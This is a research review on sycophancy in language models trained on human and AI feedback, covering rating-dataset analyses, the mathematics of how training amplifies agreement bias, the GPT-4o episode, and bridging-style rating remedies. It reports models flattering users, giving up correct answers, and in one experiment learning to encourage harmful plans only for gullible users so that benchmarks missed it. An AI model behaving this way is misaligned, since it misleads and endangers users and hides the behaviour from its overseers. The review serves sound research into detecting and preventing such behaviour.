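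Bhattacharjee and colleagues aimed to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. An answer should agree with a user who is right but correct or qualify a claim that is false, unsupported or one-sided. A study that counts all agreement as sycophancy will overstate the problem.

They examined three datasets in which people compared answers: HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each and kept those in which the user made at least one claim, nearly 42,000 in total. A grading model assessed whether the claims were valid and scored each answer from 0, for a strong challenge, to 6, for explicit validation. The table shows how often the answer people chose was more or less agreeable than the one they rejected.

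| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap for unwarranted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +0.1 |

The gap is the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. The last column counts only agreement that the grader considered unwarranted. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people's preference for validation is weak, and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. They see this as evidence against the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

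The gaps in the last column look tiny partly because the two answers rarely differed. In 84.8% of HH-RLHF comparisons, for example, either both answers contained unwarranted agreement or neither did. When only one did, people chose it about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. For agreement of any kind, the figures were 59%, 59% and 52%. Anthropic's crowdworkers, who rated HH-RLHF, thus seem to have favoured agreement almost as often when it was unwarranted as they did overall.

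Sharma's regression tried to hold other qualities constant, but these percentages don't, so the answer with unwarranted agreement may have won because it was clearer or more complete. Still, a reward model learns from the comparisons in which answers differ, so a lean of 58% to 42% could do harm despite the many ties.

The size of the gap also depends on what the user claimed.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
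|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

People in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer on contested moral and interpersonal claims at least as strongly as on valid factual claims. Preferring agreement with a valid factual claim is good judgment. Contested claims matter more for tailoring, because raters hold opposing views on them and a balanced answer would usually be best.

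Visitors to Chatbot Arena also strongly preferred validation when their moral or interpersonal claims were invalid. In both datasets, the gap for contested claims was nearly 20 points when users seemed closed to disagreement. But when Arena visitors made an invalid claim and seemed open to correction, they slightly preferred the less agreeable answer (−3.5), which suggests that people who want to hear that they are wrong reward it.

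When the researchers repeated their analysis with two other grading models, people still favoured the more agreeable answer in every dataset. But any two graders agreed on which answer was more validating in only 54% to 61% of pairs, so the overall gaps are more reliable than those for particular kinds of claim. *ELEPHANT*, another paper by Cheng and colleagues, which Bhattacharjee's team cites, similarly found slightly more sycophancy in preferred answers than in rejected ones across four datasets.

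A reward model can also learn to favor agreement from raters who have no agreement bias, because users are often right. Suppose users are right 80% of the time, and raters choose the accurate answer 82% of the time, whether or not it agrees with the user. The agreeing answer then wins 69% of comparisons. A reward model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones will score the agreeing answer about 0.8 points higher for every claim, including the false ones.

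Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn of this possibility but didn't train a reward model to check it. If it happens, a reward model could become sycophantic even though no rater preferred a false answer for its agreeableness. This may explain some of the agreement that Shapira's team found in public reward models. The remedy would be giving the reward model more knowledge, since better-behaved raters would make no difference.

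### The diverse dataset with almost no gap

Community Alignment is the most deliberately diverse of the three datasets. Its 3,603 annotators came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, while HH-RLHF had 115 annotators. Community Alignment also has by far the smallest agreement gap, which appears to count against the argument that tailored answers get past diverse pools.

Opposing opinions could not have cancelled out the gap, at least where people rated answers to their own prompts, because the grader measured agreement with the claim in the prompt, whichever side the claim was on. If annotators with opposing views had each rewarded agreement with themselves, they would all have added to the gap. The gap was near zero, which suggests that they mostly didn't. Chatbot Arena also draws on a huge pool of visitors, and its gap is nearly six times as large.

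The subjects of the conversations don't explain the difference. Community Alignment contains more claims about morals, relationships and the user's own character, and fewer about facts, but its gap is still smaller when the comparison is limited to valid factual claims, or to users who seemed closed to disagreement. Language doesn't explain it either, because the gap in the English part of the dataset is only +0.7.

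The American annotators' results vary too much to settle the question. These annotators favoured agreement with invalid factual claims (+10.1) but disliked agreement with contested claims about the user's own character (−14.2). The first figure is based on only 125 choices and the second on only 89, which count as 375 and 267 comparisons because each choice among four answers counts as three.

The gap may also be small because Zhang and colleagues supplied some of the opening prompts. Annotators have less reason to defend a claim in a supplied prompt, since it isn't theirs. If most of the graded claims came from such prompts, the small gap would fit the conjecture about author-coupled labelling.

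Bhattacharjee's team broke down its results by validity, openness, language and country, but not by who wrote the prompt. If that breakdown showed a clear gap on annotators' own prompts and none on supplied ones, it would support the conjecture. If the gap were close to zero on both, it would be hard to argue that people generally reward agreement when they rate answers to their own prompts.

The way the answers were generated probably explains why so many comparisons were ties. Chatbot Arena usually pairs answers from two different models, which may differ considerably in how readily they agree with the user. For the first turn of each conversation in Community Alignment, one model wrote three answers at once that were meant to express diverse values. The researchers then added a standard answer from Meta's Llama model. Such answers differ more in their values than in whether they challenge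 the user.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a user struggling with a loss. One answer offers comfort through faith and another secular reassurance. Neither contradicts the user, so a grader that measures validation would probably score them alike. But a religious annotator may well choose the first and an atheist the second.

Raters can therefore reward agreement with their own outlook that Bhattacharjee's measure doesn't detect. In a separate survey of 15,000 people, Zhang's team found that participants in all five countries varied widely in the values they preferred in an answer. Unless the prompt or a profile stored with it reveals the rater's values, a reward model can't predict these choices, and the preferences will largely cancel.

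Still, neither the ties nor the hidden values explain why annotators were almost indifferent when one answer did validate the user more than another. Their working conditions may have made a difference. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a visitor to Chatbot Arena may simply pick the answer they like, while a Community Alignment annotator may think more consciously about values. Zhang and colleagues trained all their annotators, tested their attention and paid them $28 to $90 an hour. Annotators explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons, and some of these explanations were audited by hand.

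People who must justify a choice may be less inclined to pick an answer just because it agrees with them, though neither team tested this. If having to justify their choices explains the small gap, an equally diverse pool of hurried raters wouldn't necessarily do as well as these annotators.

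## What happens when a model is trained against such ratings

A reward model that slightly favours agreement with whoever is asking affects users only once developers train a policy against it. That training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. For example, it should produce a policy that gives supporters and opponents of rent control different answers. The mathematics is fairly clear, but experiments on real models give mixed results, partly because models also learn to agree with users at other stages of training.

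### How training magnifies a small difference in reward

Shapira and colleagues analyse an ideal case in which training finds the best possible balance between a high average reward and staying close to the starting model. Each answer's new probability is then

new probability = old probability × e^(βr) / Z

Here r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training. Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers, and it keeps the new probabilities adding up to 1. In this ideal case, training only changes how often the model gives answers it could already write.

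Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira's team proves that

change in agreement rate = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance, Cov, is positive if two quantities tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. So agreement becomes more common exactly when the starting model's agreeing answers tend to have a higher e^(βr) than its other answers.

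In the rent control example, the reward model scored an answer 1.5 points higher if it matched the user's view. Suppose the starting model ignores that view and agrees with it half the time. With β at 1, an agreeing answer has a weight of e^1.5, or about 4.5, compared with 1 for a disagreeing answer. The covariance is 0.87 and Z is 2.74, so agreement rises by 32 percentage points, to 82%.

Raters in the example also picked the matching answer 82% of the time, so training at this strength reproduces their preference, and stronger training exaggerates it. The table shows a difference of 0.24 points, which is close to the largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for any single feature in Anthropic's crowdworker data.

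| Training strength β | Agreement if it adds 1.5 to the reward | Agreement if it adds 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 82% | 56% |
| 3 | 99% | 67% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 92% |

A preference that is barely visible in the ratings can therefore become the model's usual behaviour. Rewarding other qualities, such as clarity, doesn't weaken the effect as long as agreeing and disagreeing answers are equally clear. But if agreeing makes an answer worse and the reward model scores it lower for that, the advantage of agreeing shrinks or reverses.

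With β at 1, the same calculation for both camps gives a model that argues for rent control 82% of the time when a supporter asks and 18% when an opponent asks. If the two camps are equally large, it still argues for rent control half the time overall, as it did before training, so a developer who checked only its overall slant would see no change.

Strong training also gives extra weight to the few answers with the highest rewards. Suppose every disagreeing answer has a reward of 0, while 95% of agreeing answers have a reward of −0.2 and the other 5%, which are exceptionally charming, have a reward of 3. Agreeing answers then have a slightly lower average reward, −0.04. Training with β at 0.1 makes agreement very slightly rarer, but training with β at 1 raises it from 50% to 64%, despite the lower average reward.

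### When the model is already sure of its answer

The effect of training also depends on how often the model agreed beforehand. Shapira and colleagues rewrite the formula as

change in agreement rate = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting model's agreement rate, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average among the rest. The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when the model agrees half the time. If it agrees only 1% of the time, the factor is about 0.01. The training that raised agreement from 50% to 82% would then raise it only from 1% to about 4%. A model that almost always corrects a particular mistake gives training little agreement to amplify.

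This protection is limited because, in the example, training multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor whatever the starting rate. With β at 5, that factor is about 1,800, which would take a model from 1% agreement to 95%. Real training may not get that far, because it can reward only answers the model writes during training, and a very rare answer may never come up.

A model can also know the right answer and still abandon it when a user disagrees. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. They measured how strongly a model preferred the right answer by how much more probability it gave to that answer than to a particular wrong one. When the prompt suggested the wrong answer before the question, the models trained further after pretraining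 followed it on 12% to 52% of the questions they could otherwise answer correctly. They rarely did so on the fifth of questions where their preference for the right answer was strongest.

When the user made the same suggestion after the model had answered, these models adopted it on 61% to 100% of questions. OLMo-2 gave up all of its firmest answers, while Qwen2.5 Instruct gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers. So p in the formula has to be the model's agreement rate after the user has stated a view, which can be high even if the model is nearly certain of the answer when asked without a hint.

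### Picking the best of several answers

Developers can also use a reward model without changing the policy at all. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N answers to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest reward. A larger N puts more pressure on the policy's answers to please the reward model. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for this method:

change in agreement rate = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

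U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. When N is 32, U^(N−1) is 0.73 for an answer at the 99th percentile but only 0.04 for one at the 90th. The result therefore depends mainly on whether agreeing answers are common among the few highest-scoring ones.

Shapira's team tested this on the factual questions described earlier, in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. They divided the prompts by whether answers that agreed with the user or answers that corrected the user had the higher average reward. An ordinary instruction-trained model then wrote N new answers to each prompt, and the reward model selected the best. As N increased, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average reward and fell on the prompts where correcting answers did.

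A reward model can be expected to select the kind of answer it scores highly, but the result also shows that the difference in reward carries over to answers a model writes without being instructed to agree or to correct. The researchers had measured that difference on answers from another model, which they had instructed to do one or the other. The result also shows that optimizing against human preferences doesn't always make a model more sycophantic, because on many prompts it makes the model less so.

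The researchers also found that a model agreed with users more after reinforcement learning than before, across the full set of prompts. This seems odd, since correcting answers had the higher average reward on most of them. Perhaps the model already corrected users reliably on many of those prompts, leaving little agreement to remove. Or it may have learned a general habit of agreeing and applied it even where the reward model didn't favour it. Such a habit could spread because a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, although the formulas treat each prompt separately.

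### Training against Claude 2's reward model

Sharma and colleagues studied optimization against the reward model that Anthropic used for Claude 2. Anthropic had trained this reward model on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. The researchers measured whether feedback on an argument became more positive when the user liked the argument, whether factual answers moved towards the user's belief, and whether the model repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

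The researchers first used best-of-N selection, in which a reward model picked the highest-scoring of N answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. As N rose from 1 to 32, the selected factual answers became less sycophantic, and the selected answers about poems repeated fewer of the user's mistakes. The same reward model selected less sycophantic answers when the researchers began each conversation with an exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant acknowledged the request. The reward model could evidently distinguish less sycophantic answers, but did not rank them as highly by default.

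Two kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The model's feedback depended more on whether the user liked the argument, and the model repeated users' mistakes about poems more often. The poem result went in opposite directions with the same reward model. Sharma and colleagues leave the reason open, but the starting models and the training prompts differed. Both matter in Shapira's formula, because the covariance depends on which answers the starting model tends to give to each prompt.

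The increase in biased feedback is the result most relevant to tailoring. When two users submit the same argument, and one likes it while the other dislikes it, they get different assessments, and neither can easily check whether theirs is fair.

Sharma's team also gave the reward model a much harder task, scoring 4,096 answers to each misconception from a model instructed to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, the highest-scoring answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect judge would have reduced this to about 25%, presumably because none of the answers to those misconceptions were truthful. So when a truthful answer was available, the reward model still scored a sycophantic one higher in roughly two-thirds of cases.

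Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed. But reinforcement learning didn't remove the sycophancy, as it should have if the reward model had strongly penalized it.

### Agreement that comes from earlier stages

Outsiders usually see only the finished version of a company's model. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, studied three model families whose developers had published a version from each stage of training: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), preference training and, for two of the families, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

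Yang and colleagues used three tests of sycophancy to make nine comparisons between models before and after preference training. Sycophancy rose in four of the comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In all nine, the model's score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterwards. They conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

One of their tests comes close to measuring tailoring. A user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions on politics, philosophy or language research the model supports. The table shows how often each model picked the user's side.

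| Model | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

All three models sided with the user most of the time even before they were trained as assistants, plausibly because ordinary text that begins with someone's opinions often continues in agreement with them. Preference training raised Tülu 3's score by 7.2 points but had little or no effect on the other two. OLMo 3's largest increase after pretraining came in the final stage, which rewards the model for correct answers, so raters' agreement bias can't easily explain it.

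Yao and colleagues found a similar difference between training stages. Models deferred to claims in the prompt from pretraining onwards, and already gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. But most pretrained models largely kept their answer when the user replied only that it seemed wrong. The tendency to give way to such replies appeared after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then strengthened it in OLMo-2 and weakened it in Tülu 3.

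These results are strong evidence that a model can become sycophantic without reinforcement learning from human ratings. They are weaker evidence about what such ratings would do, because much of the preference data used to train these models didn't come from people. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), OLMo 3's developers created nearly half of their preference pairs by treating an answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as better than one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. For most of the other pairs, GPT-4.1 chose the better answer. Tülu 3's preference data also came from an AI judge. Human raters' agreement bias therefore could not directly affect these choices.

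The example answers that models imitate may also come from older chatbots. OpenAI, for instance, uses answers written by people or by existing models. If those models had learned to agree from human ratings, a new model could pick up the habit before its own preference training began. The comparisons between stages would not show where the habit came from.

Blank's team found that preference training can increase sycophancy even when nobody has rewarded agreement. They challenged OLMo 3's answers to factual questions that it could answer correctly. The share of answers it abandoned rose from 12% to 32% during preference training. Yet only 11 of roughly 260,000 training examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model wrongly giving in.

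The difference between the two Qwen models explains much of the increase. The larger one was 22.5 times as likely as the smaller one to abandon a correct answer. OLMo 3 was trained with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other without a separate reward model. It apparently learned to resemble the larger Qwen model more generally, including its tendency to give in. When the researchers trained OLMo 3 on the same pairs with the preferences reversed, it abandoned correct answers only 0.6% of the time.

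Yang and colleagues tested how often OLMo 3 gave in when users challenged its factual answers, and found that preference training raised the rate by only 3.3 points. Their users pressed harder, with four increasingly forceful replies, and the model already gave in about 60% of the time before that training. The choice of test can therefore make the same stage of training look important or almost irrelevant.

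### AI judges that reward agreement

Blank's experiment used AI-generated preferences that seemed unrelated to agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested what happens when an AI judge grades answers by written criteria that sound harmless. They had Claude Opus write a grading rubric for each of 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Their instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics encouraged it. The one for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

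For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B with a rubric that emphasized the value and another with a rubric that emphasized its opposite. They then tested the models on messages containing claims that might need correction. After 1,000 training steps, models trained to show the value agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for models trained to show its opposite. The models trained to show the value had the higher rate for all 20 values, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 percentage points.

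| Training steps | Difference in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

The growing difference fits the idea that optimization magnifies a small bias in reward. But the effect is modest, and part of it comes from the opposite rubrics, which made models less agreeable. A model trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately 37.89% of the time, so emphasizing the values added only 2 percentage points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had also searched thousands of values for ones likely to produce this effect. When they chose 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions.

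The experiment therefore shows that replacing human raters need not remove the pressure to agree, but not how sycophantic an AI judge will make a typical model. An AI judge with no stake in rent control may still follow a rubric that rewards support for the user's view. If it does, it will reward a supportive answer to a landlord and an equally supportive one to a tenant.

### A model that treated some users differently

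Williams, Carroll and colleagues give the closest demonstration of a model learning to treat raters differently in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from simulated users, whose reactions came from another language model. Each round, the model talked to these users, received the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and trained on the best and worst conversations. They used a repeated version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which doesn't need two answers to compare.

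In one setting, users asked about divisive political topics, and the model had to infer their opinions from the questions. The model already tended to agree with users before training, and by the end it strongly agreed with their politics, however extreme.

In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. Williams and colleagues had most users reward sound advice and a small minority reward encouragement. The model also saw a short description of each user, which portrayed the minority as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result didn't depend on telling the model that these users were gullible.

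To see why the other 98% didn't prevent this, we can score a thumbs-up as 1 and a thumbs-down as −1, and assume that users always react as described.

| Advice | Average score |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | −0.96 |
| Give everyone sound advice | 0.96 |
| Encourage only the 2% who reward it | 1 |

If the model had to treat everyone alike, the majority would easily outvote the minority. But because it could distinguish the groups, it could make a tiny further gain of 0.04 without losing the approval of the majority, who never saw the harmful advice and so couldn't penalize it.

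Standard published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same on them as before training. An average over many ordinary prompts can hide behaviour that only a few users encounter, much as the overall slant in the rent control example hides opposite answers to the two camps.

The experiment supports part of the argument about mixed rating pools, because it shows that a model can learn from feedback alone to behave differently for different raters, even when a large majority of them have better judgment. Williams and colleagues found the same general increase in harmful behaviour in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to Llama.

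But the therapy users differed in how susceptible they were to bad encouragement, whereas supporters and opponents of rent control differ in opinion. Most therapy users rewarded good advice and got it. If everyone in a pool rewards agreement with their own views, nearly everyone could get a distorted answer. The political setting is closer to that case, but the researchers compared the model before and after training. They didn't test whether more varied opinions in the pool increased or reduced tailoring.

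The feedback was also artificial. The researchers' prompts shaped how the simulated users reacted, and another AI model wrote descriptions that made the relevant difference between users fairly clear. Real people are less consistent and reveal less. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority of real users plausibly behave like the susceptible simulated users. They expect paid annotators to be harder to target individually, except in arrangements like Anthropic's, where annotators talk to the model themselves.

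### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing it within days and published two explanations. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed the behaviour on too much attention to short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, "across every culture and context", so OpenAI could draw on the reactions of an exceptionally diverse population.

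In the longer explanation published on May 2, OpenAI described several changes that had each looked beneficial but together may have made the model sycophantic. One was the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal. OpenAI believes that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

A made-up example shows how a modest change in weighting could do this. Suppose the main signal lowers the reward for an agreeing answer by 0.5 points, while user feedback raises it by 1.5. If user feedback is weighted at 20% and the main signal at 80%, agreeing lowers the total reward by 0.1 points. If the weight on user feedback rises to 30%, agreeing raises the total reward by 0.1 points, and training pushes the model toward agreeing.

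Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI released the model despite these concerns because users had responded well.

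An A/B test has the same weakness as an author-coupled rating pool, so testing more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the result. The experts were better placed to notice a problem because their job was to compare the model's behaviour with OpenAI's written principles, and they could try many kinds of conversation.

The case is good evidence that a large and varied population can rate a sycophantic model favourably, but weaker evidence that thumbs-up data caused the sycophancy. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and it called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't publish a comparison with a version trained without the new signal. It also didn't report whether the model gave people with different politics different substantive answers, so the incident shows flattery more clearly than tailoring.

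### Varying who does the rating

To find out whether a diverse pool prevents tailoring, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on ratings from more and less diverse pools, then compare what each model tells users with opposing views. No published study appears to have done this.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts on gender-related subjects. They trained separate models on ratings from liberals and conservatives, women and men, and white and Black participants, using the same number of ratings from each group in a pair. The resulting models differed. Those trained on liberals' ratings, for example, improved 5 percentage points more in emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'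 ratings.

But all the participants in Ali and colleagues' study rated answers from the same fixed set, and they hadn't written the prompts, so the models had no chance to learn that different people's prompts called for different answers. The researchers measured toxicity and emotional awareness, which are properties of a model's answers in general, and didn't test whether those answers changed with the user's opinions. Their results show that the choice of raters affects what a model learns, which is a good reason to recruit a varied pool, but they provide little evidence about tailoring.

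A more direct experiment could use the rent control question. One model would be trained on ratings from supporters who rate answers to their own prompts, and another on ratings from the same number of people, split evenly between supporters and opponents. Researchers would measure how much each model's answer changed with the user's view. If diversity prevents tailoring, the model trained on the mixed pool should change its answer less. If the earlier reward-model example holds, that model should change its answer at least as much, because only the mixed pool's ratings clearly separate a preference for rent control from a preference for agreement.

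## Rating and training designs that remove the advantage of tailoring

A tailored answer earns a higher rating because the person it was written to please is also the person rating it. Developers can remove this advantage by asking other people to rate the answer, or by hiding the user's opinion from the model. They can also train the model to give the same answer when the user's opinion is reversed, or deduct points when an answer agrees with the user. Some of these designs are used in real systems, while others are mainly proposals.

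### Asking the other side to rate the answer

In cross-rating, people with other views also rate an answer written for one person. In the rent control example, where a tailored answer has a quality of 6 and b is 1.5, supporters rate the answer written for them 7.5, but opponents rate it 4.5. Its average across an evenly split pool is therefore 6, below the balanced answer's 7.

A minority of ratings from opponents is enough to remove the advantage of tailoring. If w is the share of ratings from the user's own side, the tailored answer averages 6 + 1.5(2w − 1), which is below 7 whenever w is below 5/6. With one opposing rating in five, the average is 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 6.9. If raters make pairwise comparisons and follow the Bradley-Terry formula, opponents need to cast about 22% of the votes. A developer could therefore keep collecting most ratings from users and pay for a smaller number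 from people who disagree with them.

Picking the extra raters at random isn't always enough. If 90% of the pool supports rent control and the whole pool rates every answer, the answer written for supporters averages 7.2 and still beats the balanced one. The answer written for opponents averages 4.8. Training would then teach the model to tailor its answers to the majority only. Averaging each camp's ratings separately and weighting the two averages equally brings both tailored answers back to 6, but the developer has to know which camp each rater belongs to on that question.

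*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats preference learning as a causal problem and lists confounding by user-specific factors among its difficulties. Author-coupled ratings have this problem because a rater's opinion affects both the prompt they write and the answer they choose, so the data can't show whether an answer won because it suited the question or because it suited the person. The paper recommends targeted interventions in addition to passively collected data, and giving prompts to raters who didn't write them is one such intervention. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative groups of annotators, but that alone wouldn't stop tailoring if each annotator still rated only answers to their own prompts.

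Cross-rating fails if raters side with the user, although removing the user's opinion from the prompt before the second rater reads it should help. It is also hard to do in practice, because users may not want strangers to read their conversations, and the second rater would usually have to judge a live chat after it had ended.

### How bridging separates quality from agreement

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, has collected ratings from opposing camps on a large scale. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. At first, a note appeared publicly if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful. In 2022, the company (then called Twitter) replaced this rule with bridging, which favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other.

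Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, named after the system's original title, predict each rating as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how lenient a particular rater is. i_n is how helpful people find the note after accounting for the other terms. The last term measures how well the rater's viewpoint, f_u, matches the note's, f_n. It is positive if they are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The model infers all these values from the ratings, so raters don't have to state their politics.

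The term i_n corresponds to quality in the report's earlier formula, and f_u × f_n corresponds to the agreement bonus, b × m. Under the original rule, a note was published if i_n was at least 0.40. The other terms don't count towards that score because they describe the raters, or their match with the note, and would change if different people rated the note.

For example, suppose a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The value of μ + i_u is 0.5 for every rater, 90% of raters have a viewpoint of +1, and the other 10% have a viewpoint of −1.

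| | Majority camp finds it helpful | Minority camp finds it helpful | All raters | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0 |
| Bridging note | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.4 |

Both notes would pass the 84% rule. Bridging attributes the partisan note's popularity to its match with the majority's viewpoint and publishes only the other one. (These figures leave out the penalties that the real model places on large values.)

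Those penalties matter when only one camp rates a note. The penalty on i_n is five times as heavy as the one on viewpoints, so the model attributes approval to viewpoint where it can. If everyone in the majority camp likes a note and nobody else rates it, i_n is about 0.08, regardless of the camp's size.

Bridging therefore can't run on chatbot answers that only one person sees, because that person's rating is equally consistent with a good answer and a flattering one. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, point out that recommendation systems use the same formula for the opposite purpose, to choose the items closest to each user's position. A model that tailors its answers does much the same, but writes the items itself.

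A reward model might supply the missing ratings. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes training one to predict how various types of user would rate a note, and using it for reinforcement learning. A similar model for chatbots could predict how both a supporter and an opponent of rent control would rate each answer. It would still need some real cross-ratings to learn from, and a policy trained against it would exploit any errors in its predictions.

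### How well bridging works in practice

Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter showed people misleading posts with or without notes. In a survey in December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with the post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. Republicans' ratings of the notes' helpfulness improved by about 10 percentage points, compared with 3 for Democrats. But the team had used this survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to exaggerate the chosen algorithm's advantage. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction was about 26%, and there was no significant difference between the parties.

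*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared the months before and after the switch to bridging. Contributors split less cleanly into two opposing groups after the switch (a measure of this division fell from 0.740 to 0.649), but they gave one another more negative ratings. Outside evaluators gave notes sampled from after the switch a higher average score, 28.8 against 15.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. Bridging also left more notes without a verdict. Other things changed during the same period, so bridging may not have caused all of these differences.

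A fall in partisan rating isn't necessarily good news, because the minority camp's share of raters can also shrink. In September 2022, X began tying contributors' right to write notes to how often their ratings matched the final verdict. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 1,202 people who were active before and after this change. The correlation between their ratings and how well each note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. In the wider pool, the minority camp's share of raters fell from 41.6% to 36.2%.

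Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that minority raters had started to anticipate what the majority would decide. The correlation would also be lower if the raters had become fairer, so the figures don't fully establish their conclusion. But the incentive is clearly bad for cross-rating, because if a company pays opposing raters more when they match the consensus, some will stop reporting the disagreement it hired them for.

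Bridging also needs a lot of ratings. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's algorithm on simulated notes whose true quality they knew. When every rater judged every note, the algorithm left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. When ratings were about as sparse as on X, it left more than 40% of them unpublished in every condition they tried. If the notes were also highly polarised, almost 80% of those it published were unhelpful. The notes in the sparse tests varied more in quality, so sparsity may not explain the whole difference.

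A chatbot company could assign people to rate particular answers, whereas X has to wait for volunteers. The cost would still be considerable, because a note on X effectively needs at least 10 ratings before it can appear, while developers have usually collected one judgment per comparison.

The raters must also disagree about the relevant things. X's algorithm places all raters on a single line, which mostly reflects left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted its basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found a second divide, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that hardly divided left and right, the published share fell from 71.5% to 11.7% as disagreement along this second divide grew. Some of those notes may simply have been less helpful.

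The same problem could affect cross-rating. A pool with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans might consist almost entirely of people who trust public health agencies. An answer about vaccines that appeals to this trust would then get high ratings from both parties.

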